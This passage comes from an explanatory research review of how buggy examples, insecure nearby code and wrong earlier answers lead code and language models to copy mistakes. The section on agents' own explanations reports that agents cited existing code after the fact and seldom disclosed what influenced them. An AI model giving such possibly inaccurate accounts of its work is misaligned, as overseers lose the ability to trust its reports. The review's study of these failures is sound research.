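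Jones and Steinhardt see this as reliance on irrelevant information. For some of the lines, though, copying is a sensible prediction. Programmers often give every function in a file a placeholder such as `pass`, which does nothing, and fill in the code later, so after one placeholder, another is quite likely. That doesn't explain why both models also repeated `print("Hello world!")` more than half the time.

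Copying may account for nearly all of Codex's drop in accuracy. In the `pass` condition, Codex didn't copy the line in 7.3% of its answers. If all its correct answers were among these, it got about 41% of the answers without the line right, which is no worse than usual. The same calculation for CodeGen gives only about 10%, well below its usual 25.6%, so the extra function must also have harmed its code in some other way.

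In a second experiment, the wrong function was an attempt at the same problem. Jones and Steinhardt added a wrong ending to the first few lines of a correct solution, such as a loop that prints each input. They then repeated the problem with the same correct opening and let the model finish it. When the opening had at least one line, Codex reused the start of the loop in 32 to 61% of its answers and the print statement in 26 to 44%. When the wrong ending instead joined the inputs as text, Codex reused the final line in 26 to 46% of its answers but copied the entire wrong function in only 7 to 12%.

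Accuracy fell in this experiment too, but some answers that reused the loop were correct. The models apparently combined pieces of the wrong function with their own code. Jones and Steinhardt compare this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have just heard. This mixing is a looser form of copying, and it provides little evidence for or against the competence reading.

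These results come from an earlier generation of models. OpenAI and Salesforce trained Codex and CodeGen to continue code, whereas the coding assistants of 2026 have had extensive post-training. Instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels, and it may also weaken the effect of buggy examples. Repeating the comparison between correct and buggy examples on a current model would test this.

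### A bug in the unfinished function

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied what happens when the mistake is in the function the model has to finish. An unfinished function can't be tested, so they defined a bug by its effect on the completed program. Let *s* be the correct beginning of a program and *c* a continuation such that *s* followed by *c* meets the program's description. A potential bug is a small edit that changes *s* to *s′*, such that *s′* followed by *c* no longer meets the description.

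A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difficulty:

```
def any_close(numbers, limit):
    """True if two of the numbers differ by less than limit."""
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i == j:      # the correct version has i != j
```

The correct version compares each number with all the others, and the natural next step is to return `True` if the difference between `a` and `b` is below the limit. After the bug, the same step compares each number only with itself. The difference is always zero, so the function returns `True` for any list that isn't empty, provided the limit is above zero. The model can still complete the function correctly by writing `continue` to skip the comparison of a number with itself, and then comparing the remaining pairs. But it has to notice the changed symbol and depart from the usual way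 of writing the function.

Dinh and colleagues made 1,896 such beginnings from HumanEval solutions by replacing one operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-`. They made another 292 from programming contests, using the first half of a rejected program and of the same user's later, accepted version. These are the pass rates for three sizes of CodeGen:

| Bugs | Model size | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | No beginning |
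|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed operator | 350 million | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| One changed operator | 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| One changed operator | 16 billion | 68.9% | 4.4% | 20.2% |
| Contest programs | 350 million | 27.6% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Contest programs | 2 billion | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Contest programs | 16 billion | 49.4% | 8.0% | 17.6% |

Every model did worse with a buggy beginning than with none, as did two versions of another model, InCoder. This happened even when the bug was a single wrong symbol in several lines of otherwise helpful code. Repairing the code before or after completion helped with the changed operators, but the pass rate stayed far below that for a correct beginning.

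The pass rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1% mostly because the bug was still in the finished programs, rather than because the model's own code got worse. Dinh and colleagues took the continuations that the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen had written after a buggy beginning and attached them to the correct beginning. The resulting programs passed 40.8% of the time, so the model had largely continued as if the bug weren't there.

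This fits the intended-task reading better than the competence reading, since the model mostly completed the function the programmer intended. But it may not have detected the bug. Dinh and colleagues suspect that the models ignore small changes and fall back on common patterns from training. The remaining 14-point gap could come partly from worse code and partly from continuations that adapted to the bug and so no longer fit the correct beginning.

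The swap barely helped with the contest programs. Continuations written after the buggy half passed 4.3% of the time with that half and 4.6% with the correct one. Insensitivity to small changes can't fully explain these failures. The two halves of a contest pair can differ in several places, so a continuation that fits one may not work with the other. The models may also have written worse code, but this test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

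In 25 of the original contest-program pairs, no continuation could have succeeded because the buggy half was certain to produce a wrong answer on some input, for instance by printing a result under the wrong condition. The researchers kept these cases because they met the definition. The models did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line of the given code, perhaps because it is easier to work around a mistake before other code depends on it. A low pass rate therefore partly reflects how hard it is to make up for the mistake in later code, and an assistant that could edit the earlier line would face a much easier problem.

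### Bugs that are not in the prompt

Models also write bugs when the code they are given doesn't contain them. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 16,899 bugs from ManySStuBs4J, a dataset of bugs that developers of open-source Java projects had fixed by changing a single statement. The researchers gave each model the code above that statement and checked whether it wrote the original bug, the fix or something else. They left out bugs whose fixes had changed other parts of the code, so the prompt was the same for the buggy and fixed versions.

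| Model | Parameters | Known bugs written | Known fixes written | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 160 million | 3,429 | 1,635 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder | 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen | 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen | 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| Codex, smaller version | 12 billion (estimated) | 3,775 | 1,833 | 2.06 |
| Codex, larger version | 175 billion (estimated) | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |

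In each family, the larger model wrote more of the known bugs but also more of the fixes, and its ratio of fixes to bugs was higher. The larger Codex's output matched neither the bug nor the fix in 10,180 cases. Jesse and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand and found that about 90% were wrong.

The ratio of two bugs to one fix comes from a dataset that contains only places where a programmer had made a mistake. Earlier research had found about one such bug in every 1,600 lines, so the ratio doesn't mean that Codex wrote twice as much buggy code as correct code in general. A model that predicts what programmers write should often make the same mistake in these places, even if it has never seen that particular bug.

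Adding a comment to the prompt changed the results considerably. When the researchers added an automatically generated comment describing the correct code, the larger Codex wrote 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs, almost one to one. But this comment revealed part of the answer, since it was generated from the fixed code. Comments generated from the buggy statement instead worsened the ratio of bugs to fixes for every version of PolyCoder and CodeGen, from 1.30 to about 1.54 for the largest CodeGen, but improved it for Codex, from 1.96 to about 1.56. The weaker models seem to have followed the mistaken description, whereas Codex benefited from having any description.

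Jesse and colleagues couldn't check whether the models had seen the bugs in training, because the developers had not published the training data. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) reran the test on models including StarCoder2, whose training code is public. They searched that code for each bug and its fix, together with some of the surrounding lines. They found neither the bug nor the fix for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14% and only the bug for 7%.

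The models wrote the bug more often than the fix in all four groups, and most often when the training code contained only the bug, so memory plays a part. But memory can't easily explain the results for pairs where the training code contained neither version, let alone those where it contained only the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs are natural mistakes, which resemble many other slips in the training code. The search could also miss a bug that appeared in slightly different surrounding code, so a model may have seen something similar even when the search found neither version.

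They also measured the probabilities that the models gave to the two versions and concluded that the models "know" the fix is better. That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. When neither version was in the training code, StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters favoured the fix in 76% of pairs when judged by the least probable word fragment in each version, but in only 57% when judged by perplexity, a standard measure that takes every fragment into account. The preference on the first measure was also stronger when the training code contained only the bug (78%) than when it contained only the fix (68%), which would be odd if the measure reflected knowledge of the correct code.

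The clearest sign of memorization comes from Defects4J, a collection of bugs that researchers have long used to test tools that find and repair faults. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code before each of 546 Defects4J bugs and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and fixed versions. GPT-4o's line was identical to the fixed version 151 times and to the buggy version 152 times. It therefore matched one of the two in 55% of cases, but it matched only 34% of ordinary lines, which came mostly from the same files. The other six models matched one of the two versions less often than they matched ordinary lines.

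Guo and colleagues classed 184 of GPT-4o's lines as buggy, and 152 of these (83%) were exact copies of the historical bug. On a collection of bugs from late 2021 to 2023, which the model was less likely to have seen, 117 of 567 buggy lines (21%) were exact copies. On that collection, GPT-4o also reproduced the fix exactly more often than the bug, 212 times to 117. The paper's abstract gives an average of 44% exact copies across the seven models on Defects4J, but the counts in its main table work out at about 40%.

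Guo and colleagues also conclude that models are about as likely to write buggy code as correct code in these places. That is harder to establish, because they didn't run the programs. When a line didn't exactly match either the buggy or the correct version, they classed it by which one it resembled more. A bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters, so such a line could be classed either way almost by chance, which would itself push the ratio towards one to one.

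Guo and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. It reproduced 76 of the fixes and 65 of the bugs exactly, so reasoning before answering did not stop it from writing known bugs. This still doesn't test the competence reading on a reasoning model, because they didn't compare the code it wrote after buggy examples with the code it wrote after correct ones.

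## Insecure and low-quality code in a repository

In OpenAI's 2021 test, where Codex wrote worse functions after buggy ones, the researchers put the buggy functions in the prompt. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for searching a project's files, editing them and running programs, finds such code by itself. If a developer asks an agent to add a page to a website, it usually opens some of the existing pages first to see how they query the database and report errors. The model's prompt then contains code that nobody chose as an example or checked for quality, placed before the new code much as labelled reviews are placed before an unlabelled one.

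Coding agents tend to follow existing code even when they have a clear preference of their own. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a function to a small web service, and studied six choices in which either option works, such as whether to call a field `completed` or `is_completed`. For each choice, the agents favored one option when the repository (the project's collection of files) had no comparable code, and they used it in 359 of 360 runs overall. When all the existing functions used the opposite option, the agents switched to it, again in 359 of 360 runs. For one choice about code structure, they used a lookup table in 59 of 60 runs without comparable code, but in none of 60 when the existing code used chains of `if` statements.

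The task description asked the agents to follow existing conventions without naming any of the choices, so these figures partly measure how well the agents follow instructions. But the agents still had to decide which code set the convention, and they mostly followed nearby code. They adopted the choice used in three existing files in 96% of runs when those files handled the same kind of data as the new function, but in only 4% when the files handled another kind. In one test with GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples to different files raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to all 15.

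The convention reading predicts this, and most users would welcome it because both options are correct. The same behavior becomes a problem if the nearby code is unsafe.

### The same task beside secure and insecure code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, kept each task the same and changed only the security of the surrounding code. In their first set of 96 tasks, an agent writes one of 24 small web applications in one of four programming frameworks. The repository already holds up to five finished applications. The new application doesn't depend on these neighbours, but it could have at least one of the same types of vulnerability, such as letting a visitor read files outside the permitted folder. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, both of which work correctly, and also ran the tasks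 with no neighbours. A new application succeeds only if it passes its functional tests and withstands prepared attacks.

The second set has 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory error, and the agent fills the gap from a description that doesn't mention security. The two tasks in a pair differ in how secure the similar code elsewhere in the project is. One task uses the original project, and the other uses a copy in which the researchers edited the similar code by hand. The agent succeeds if the project builds and an input known to trigger the old error no longer triggers it.

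One of these tasks comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The missing code builds a file path, and the safe version includes a bounds check, which prevents the program from writing past the end of the memory reserved for the path. A file for another type of card contains similar code. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions of the task and included the check only when the file had one.

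Across the 20 pairs, the average success rate of five agents was 35.4 percentage points lower with insecure code nearby than with secure code. On the web applications, which three of the agents attempted, the average gap was 7.8 points. The paper prints both figures with a percent sign, but they are percentage-point differences. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of its C and C++ attempts with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code. The paper counts this drop as 49%, but the relative drop is 54%.

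The 7.8-point gap doesn't mean that insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by 7.8 points. More than half of it comes from the benefit of secure neighbours. These are the changes relative to having no neighbours, in percentage points, with the approximate entries worked out from the averages and the other figures:

| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
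| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

The harm from insecure neighbours is small enough that chance could explain some of it. Each success rate comes from 288 attempts, so the difference between two rates could have a standard error of about 4 points, though using the same tasks in both conditions should reduce it. All three agents moved in the same direction, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation. The C and C++ gaps, at 25 to 49 points, are much too large to attribute to chance, although they come from only 20 pairs of tasks. Those tasks have no version without similar code, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is harm and how much is help.

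Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger in C and C++ because the agents have to use the surrounding code to do the task, whereas they can ignore the neighbouring web applications. This fits the preference for nearby files that Zhu and colleagues found. But the two sets also differ in vulnerability types and scoring. A web application can fail for many reasons unrelated to its neighbours, so the neighbours can have less effect on its score.

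### Flaws that match the task

If the competence reading holds, a missing password safeguard in existing code should make an agent more likely to make other security mistakes too. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by giving agents neighbours whose types of vulnerability didn't apply to the new application. Both secure and insecure neighbours led to only small changes, which were inconsistent across agents, even though the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. In another test, when the neighbours were insecure in just one respect, the agents made more mistakes of that type, especially in protecting passwords, restricting access to files and preventing attackers from running scripts in a visitor's browser. Other types of mistake changed little.

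This is fairly strong evidence against a broad competence reading. A narrower version could still be true, in which the model infers that the programmer knows nothing about, say, password storage, but that version predicts almost the same behaviour as the convention reading or copying. The tests also cover only security, so they don't show whether insecure code nearby makes ordinary bugs more common.

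A missing check can look like a convention. If none of the similar functions in a project checks the length of its input, a programmer might reasonably assume that another part of the program already does. In these tasks that assumption would be wrong, because the researchers had confirmed that the memory error occurs without the check.

### The agents' own explanations

Sun and colleagues also asked three agents, GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, why they had written their code as they did. In 76.5% of cases on average, the agent said it had followed another part of the project that had a similar vulnerability. The researchers conclude that agents cite existing code style as "a primary reason". This slightly overstates the evidence, because they counted any answer that explicitly mentioned following such code, whether or not it was the main reason given.

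The agents' answers favour the convention reading if they are accurate, but they may not be, because the agents gave them after writing the code, with the whole session still in the prompt, including the files they had opened. An agent could cite its code's resemblance to an existing function as the reason, whatever had actually produced the code. The researchers questioned only agents that had written vulnerable code with insecure code nearby. Questions about secure solutions, and about vulnerable ones written with secure code nearby, would also have been useful. If agents often cited existing code as the reason for writing vulnerable code even when the nearby code was secure, their explanations would deserve little trust.

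The main experiment supports the answers in one respect, since changing the nearby code changed what the agents wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of attempts with secure code nearby and in 58% with insecure code. If 9% would have failed even with secure code nearby, the insecure code accounts for the other 49 percentage points, or about 84% of the failures in that condition. This is close to the share of answers that mention existing code, although GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the agents questioned.

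The agents' answers can't show how the existing code influenced them. An agent could accurately report that it had followed a similar function whether it copied a few lines from that function or treated the missing check as a project-wide rule. Agents often recognise the flaw when asked to review their code, but this is consistent with both explanations.

Agents seldom mention such influences unless someone asks. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a test in which a project's instruction file contained an outdated line. Agents said where the outdated path came from in only 2 of 133 runs. When the line gave a command for running tests, agents almost always used it. After the researchers deleted the line, agents used the outdated path in just 1 of 80 runs, so the line was clearly the cause. An agent's silence about a file is therefore poor evidence that the file had no effect.

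### A safety check in another image reader

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of individual pieces of code, using 145 tasks built from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. As in the C and C++ tasks, a model has to replace a missing piece of code without being told that security matters. In most of the experiments, the researchers choose which other code goes into the prompt, using 13 selection methods and several controls, instead of having an agent explore the project.

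One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The missing code reads the width and height of a GIF image, and a width of zero can make the program divide by zero. The library's other image readers have a check that rejects such images, but the task description doesn't mention the danger. When given any of four selections of code that lacked this check, GPT-5.4 wrote a reader that passed all the functional tests but failed on a zero-width GIF in every run. A fifth selection included the check, in the library's reader for Targa images. With that selection, GPT-5.4 reproduced the check and its code was secure in every run.

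Checking for zero is elementary programming, so GPT-5.4 was presumably already able to do it. It seems to have picked up from the Targa reader that this kind of function needs the check. But the researchers chose the case as an illustration, and most tasks were harder to fix. Supplying the relevant safeguards and the path untrusted data takes to the vulnerable operation raised the share of secure solutions across all tasks from 12.6% to 24.8%.

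Insecure examples had the opposite effect. In 74 of the tasks, the project contained other code with the same weakness. When Yu and colleagues added a piece of that code to a prompt that already included the right safeguards, the share of programs that worked but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points. Unrelated code of the same length, in the same position, raised it by 0.6 points, so the insecure example's content mattered far more than its length.

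Imitation still explains only a minority of the insecure programs. Of the programs that worked but were open to attack, automatic checks classed 19% as imitations of an insecure example in the prompt. For 44%, the prompt lacked an adequate safeguard. A program can belong to both groups. The imitation label was right only 72% of the time.

Agents that choose their own context often miss the safeguards. In 1,305 runs with three agent set-ups, they came across the relevant safeguard 27 to 36% of the time. When the project contained a matching insecure example, they came across that example 43 to 51% of the time. Only 9% of their searches named a security concept. Yu and colleagues point out that safeguards often sit in a central part of the project and look nothing like the task, while functions with the same flaw closely resemble it. A search for similar code is therefore likely to find the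 flawed functions rather than the safeguard.

Agents that had seen an insecure example wrote working but vulnerable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for those that hadn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with added examples, because the agents chose which files to open and may have chosen differently on harder tasks.

### An experiment with 200 vulnerable functions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding tools. They concluded that models don't learn vulnerabilities from examples in their context, and that repaired examples don't reduce vulnerabilities. They used 200 real C and C++ functions with known vulnerabilities and the repaired versions of those functions. Each of six models saw one version of a function and then wrote a new function, and a language model judged whether the new function had the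 same type of vulnerability. The judge found it in 48.7% of cases after vulnerable examples and 45.4% after repaired ones. The difference for individual models ranged from 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points and was never statistically significant.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The main prompt asked for a function that solved a different problem in a different domain, written in the same programming style but with different logic. If the example fails to check the length of a text and the new function does arithmetic, the model may have nowhere to repeat the mistake. Sun and colleagues also found little effect when the neighbours' vulnerabilities didn't apply to the new application.

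This can't be the full explanation if another of the survey's results is right. In one prompt, Wu and colleagues asked for exactly the same coding patterns, including the same approach to error handling "(or lack thereof)". They report that the outcome was consistent across prompts but give no separate figures.

The experiment was also too small to detect a moderate effect in any one model. With 200 functions in each condition and rates near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it would need to be about 10 points to be significant. The test would usually miss an effect the size of the 6.3-point one Yu and colleagues measured. All six models did slightly worse after vulnerable examples, which may point to a small effect. But the models saw the same functions, so their results are not independent.

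A fallible judge makes real differences look smaller still:

measured difference = (share of real flaws detected − share of false alarms) × real difference

Suppose the judge detects 70% of real flaws but also reports a flaw in 40% of functions that don't have one. A real difference of 10 points in the share of flawed functions would then appear as 3 points. These numbers are invented, but the survey suggests that language models are unreliable judges. In another of its experiments, the same six models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 at detecting vulnerabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sun and colleagues and Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by running attacks on the finished programs.

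The results Wu and colleagues report are also inconsistent. They counted an average of 47.8 vulnerabilities per model that appeared only after the vulnerable example and 31.2 that appeared only after the repaired one. With 200 functions, this implies a difference of about 8 percentage points, but their table gives 3.3.

Two other differences matter less than they might seem to. Wu and colleagues used single prompts rather than agents, but so did Yu and colleagues in their main experiments. Wu and colleagues also gave only one example, but Yu and colleagues measured an effect with a single insecure example. The results from the 200 functions suggest that one vulnerable example has at most a modest effect on an unrelated function.

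### Messy code, duplication and missing tests

There is much less evidence on other aspects of code quality. The most careful experiment is in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026). Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes the software they used to measure cleanliness. They prepared six pairs of repositories. The two in each pair behave identically, but one is messier, with problems such as duplicated logic, unused code and overlong functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version. Its code passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner repositories and 92.1% in the messier ones, so the mess made no real difference to whether the code worked. The agent did work more efficiently in the cleaner repositories, where it returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

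The equal pass rates are only weak evidence against the competence reading, because the existing code was messy but still worked. Trivedi and Schmitt did not measure how clean the agent's code was, so the agent could have passed just as many tests while adding more duplication.

Other evidence is correlational. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models are less likely to break a program when reorganising code that scores well on maintainability, while Claude Code showed no significant difference. This may not involve imitation, since confusing code is harder to change safely. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, describes studies that found many code smells, or signs of poor design, in AI-written changes to public projects, and an analysis that found a rising share of copied and pasted code. These studies can't show whether the agents picked up these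 habits from the surrounding files.

Flaws in generated code may also come from training data. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) finds that the code smells in generated code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggests that models acquire them in training. If so, an agent could produce the same flaws as a repository without having learned them from it.

The same difficulty arises when agents build on their own work. According to *SlopCodeBench* (2026), programs that agents extend step by step are on average 2.3 times as verbose as human-maintained repositories and score twice as high on a measure of structural decay. The agents may be imitating their earlier code, or they may simply add some clutter at each step. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by replacing the program with a clean equivalent halfway through and checking whether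 the next addition is cleaner.

The evidence is strongest for naming and structure, where Zhu and colleagues changed the existing code and measured what the agents wrote next. None of these studies did the same for duplication or tests. For example, none removed a project's tests to see whether an agent would write fewer of its own. An agent might well do so, since agents readily gave up their preferred lookup tables, but a missing test is a different kind of precedent from a visible chain of `if` statements.

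## Wrong worked solutions and the model's own earlier mistakes

A worked solution gives a model more to follow than a label or a short function does. It contains a method, intermediate steps and an answer, and any of these can be wrong. If the faulty solution is for a different problem, the model can't repeat the answer, so lower accuracy would suggest that it has picked up a bad method or a lower standard. If the solution is for the same problem, copying is a simpler explanation for the lower accuracy.

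### Faulty reasoning about other problems

Early studies found that incorrect reasoning in the examples did little harm. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds with many more examples in the prompt. They used school mathematics problems, questions about dates, and puzzles about whether a coin still shows heads after several people each flip it or leave it alone. In some prompts they kept the correct reasoning but made the final answers wrong, swapping "yes" and "no" in the coin puzzles and inserting random numbers or dates in the other problems. In others they kept the final answers but put errors in the reasoning, for instance by swapping plus and minus signs.

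With four or five examples, neither wrong reasoning nor wrong answers made much difference. With 40, each cut accuracy on the mathematics and date questions by about half. On the coin puzzles, wrong reasoning did little harm as long as the answers were right, but wrong answers caused the sharpest decline because the model began to reverse its own answers.

The coin result fits the convention reading, and it appeared even in an 8-billion-parameter model. Reversing an answer may be easier here than with flipped labels alone, because the model has already written out the reasoning that leads to the true answer.

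The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Random numbers follow no rule, so the model can't work out which wrong answer should come next. It may have reasoned less carefully, as the competence reading predicts, or it may have reasoned correctly and then written an unrelated number, as all 40 examples did. Checking whether the model's final answers followed from its reasoning would help separate these explanations. The result with exchanged signs is unclear for a similar reason, because the model may simply have imitated them.

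Yang, Yang and colleagues also found that the model's word-by-word probabilities fluctuated more after faulty examples, and they suggest that the model had detected the errors. The same fluctuation could arise if the examples and the model's prior knowledge simply favoured different continuations.

Strong models may not need worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that such examples no longer improve the mathematical reasoning of models like Qwen2.5, though they still help weaker ones such as Llama 2 7B. Part of the apparent benefit had come from a common scoring program that took the last number in the output as the answer. The program often missed the real answer when the model had no examples showing the expected layout.

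Cheng, Pan and colleagues also replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", or shuffled all the words, and accuracy mostly held up. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. But scrambled text contains no method for a model to adopt. A readable solution with a wrong step might still influence the model, so this test doesn't show that strong models resist faulty reasoning.

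Reasoning models don't always ignore worked examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five of them detailed, high-quality solutions to closely related problems. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

The researchers attribute this partly to copying. In one case, the example forbade choosing two neighbouring items, while the new problem forbade choosing three neighbouring chairs. The model solved the new problem as if it forbade choosing two neighbouring chairs.

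Another illustration from Wang, Liang and colleagues is less convincing. The new problem concerns numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. They treat this as a step wrongly carried over from the example. But the conclusion is true if each digit appears once, because the digits total 36 and no other way of dividing that total between odd and even positions passes the test for divisibility by 11.

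If even correct solutions can lower accuracy, a drop after wrong ones may not be caused by their errors. The most informative experiments therefore compare wrong solutions with correct ones, or look at which mistakes the model makes.

### Wrong attempts at the same problem

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems accompanied by one or two failed attempts. The prompt told the model to check each attempt before writing a new solution. The attempts were real outputs from the open-weight models that did best on each task. The study kept only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which left, for example, 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024. Each tested model wrote 16 solutions per problem.

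These are some of the scores on four sets of competition problems, without any attempt in the prompt and then with one failed attempt (HMMT is another mathematics competition):

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% → 88.1% | 87.5% → 81.7% | 76.6% → 77.7% | 91.1% → 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% → 98.8% | 94.2% → 90.4% | 90.6% → 87.5% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
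| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% → 43.8% | 66.8% → 55.3% | 48.8% → 39.8% | 61.0% → 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% → 17.5% | 51.9% → 18.8% | 40.2% → 13.3% | 58.6% → 20.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% → 41.3% | 54.8% → 31.3% | 39.1% → 35.6% | 49.7% → 36.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6% → 30.6% | 45.7% → 20.2% | 21.9% → 22.3% | 42.3% → 34.2% |

GPT-5's score on AIME 2024 fell by one answer out of 160, but it fell by about 6 points on two of the other sets. The strongest models were clearly less affected than GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps partly because the failed attempts came from weaker models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could probably spot those models' mistakes more easily than their own.

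On multiple-choice questions, the models often seem to have adopted the wrong answer from the failed attempt. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. On the harder GPQA questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no attempt in the prompt, 16.9% with one failed attempt and 13.2% with two. If the failed attempts had only made the model guess more, its score should have stayed nearer to 25%, although hard questions can have a wrong option that a model tends to pick even without seeing a failed attempt.

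To measure what the models took from the attempts, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as its leaves and the operations where branches join. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or relabels a single element. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 8:

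```
Failed attempt:   (8 − 4) × (3 + 2) = 20
Solution A:       (8 − 4) × (3 × 2) = 24
Solution B:       ((4 + 2) − 3) × 8 = 24
```

Solution A differs from the failed attempt only in replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. Solution B groups the numbers differently and takes several changes. If the failed attempt had no influence, seeing it would not change how likely the model is to arrive at B.

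In the experiment, answers written after a failed attempt were significantly closer to that attempt than answers written without it, even when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong. This suggests copying rather than a general fall in quality, which would produce more mistakes but would not be expected to make them resemble this particular attempt.

However, the average distance doesn't show how much each answer borrowed from the attempt. It would fall if every answer kept part of the attempt's structure, or if a few answers repeated the attempt exactly and the rest were unaffected. Closeness also isn't always harmful, since solution A is both close and correct.

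### The same wrong answer several times over

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often a model's mistake is the one it has just seen. In the conversation used for their GPQA test, the user asks a question and the assistant gives a wrong answer. The same exchange repeats, with no objection from the user, before the model has to answer. In another version, the user suggests a wrong answer once. The researchers picked the wrong answer at random from the available options, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake the model was inclined to make.

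The table gives the share of each model's wrong choices that matched the error in the conversation:

| Model | 2 wrong turns | 5 wrong turns | 10 wrong turns | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58% | 65% | 75% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% | 74% |
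| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% | 47% |

Nam and colleagues report that over 75% of wrong choices repeated the error, but all seven models exceeded that figure only after ten wrong turns. If a model spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, 33% would repeat the error. Compared with that baseline, a user's suggestion had almost no effect on which mistakes Gemma 2 2B made, while after ten wrong turns nearly all of its mistakes repeated the error.

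This is strong evidence of copying, because the answers became more uniform, whereas a fall in competence would scatter them. After ten wrong turns, Gemma 2 9B gave the same option in all 50 attempts at each question. The format makes copying especially likely, because the new question is identical to the earlier ones and the same answer followed it each time. Even the simplest copying mechanism could produce this result.

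The same study tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming. Incorrect code in five earlier assistant turns lowered their accuracy by 36% on average, and incorrect code suggested by the user lowered it by 45%. But the study tested each model on 50 problems selected because that model had failed them on its first try. The results therefore show that wrong code makes models less likely to solve problems they already find difficult, but not how much it would lower accuracy on problems they normally solve. The scores also can't be used to rank the three models, because each faced a different set of problems.

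On 43 geometry problems that the researchers hadn't selected in this way, a wrong number in the conversation lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 37 to 39%.

Correct code in the conversation can influence a model in the same way as buggy code. For five programming problems, Nam and colleagues put a working but unusual solution into the conversation. One solution listed the answer to each of the six possible inputs. When the sample solution appeared in five earlier turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a single program in all 50 attempts on three of the five problems, where it had previously written between 3 and 27 different ones.

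### A history of wrong sums

Testing whether past mistakes make a model less accurate in general requires a different design. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total is 12 after "apple" and 7 after "chair".

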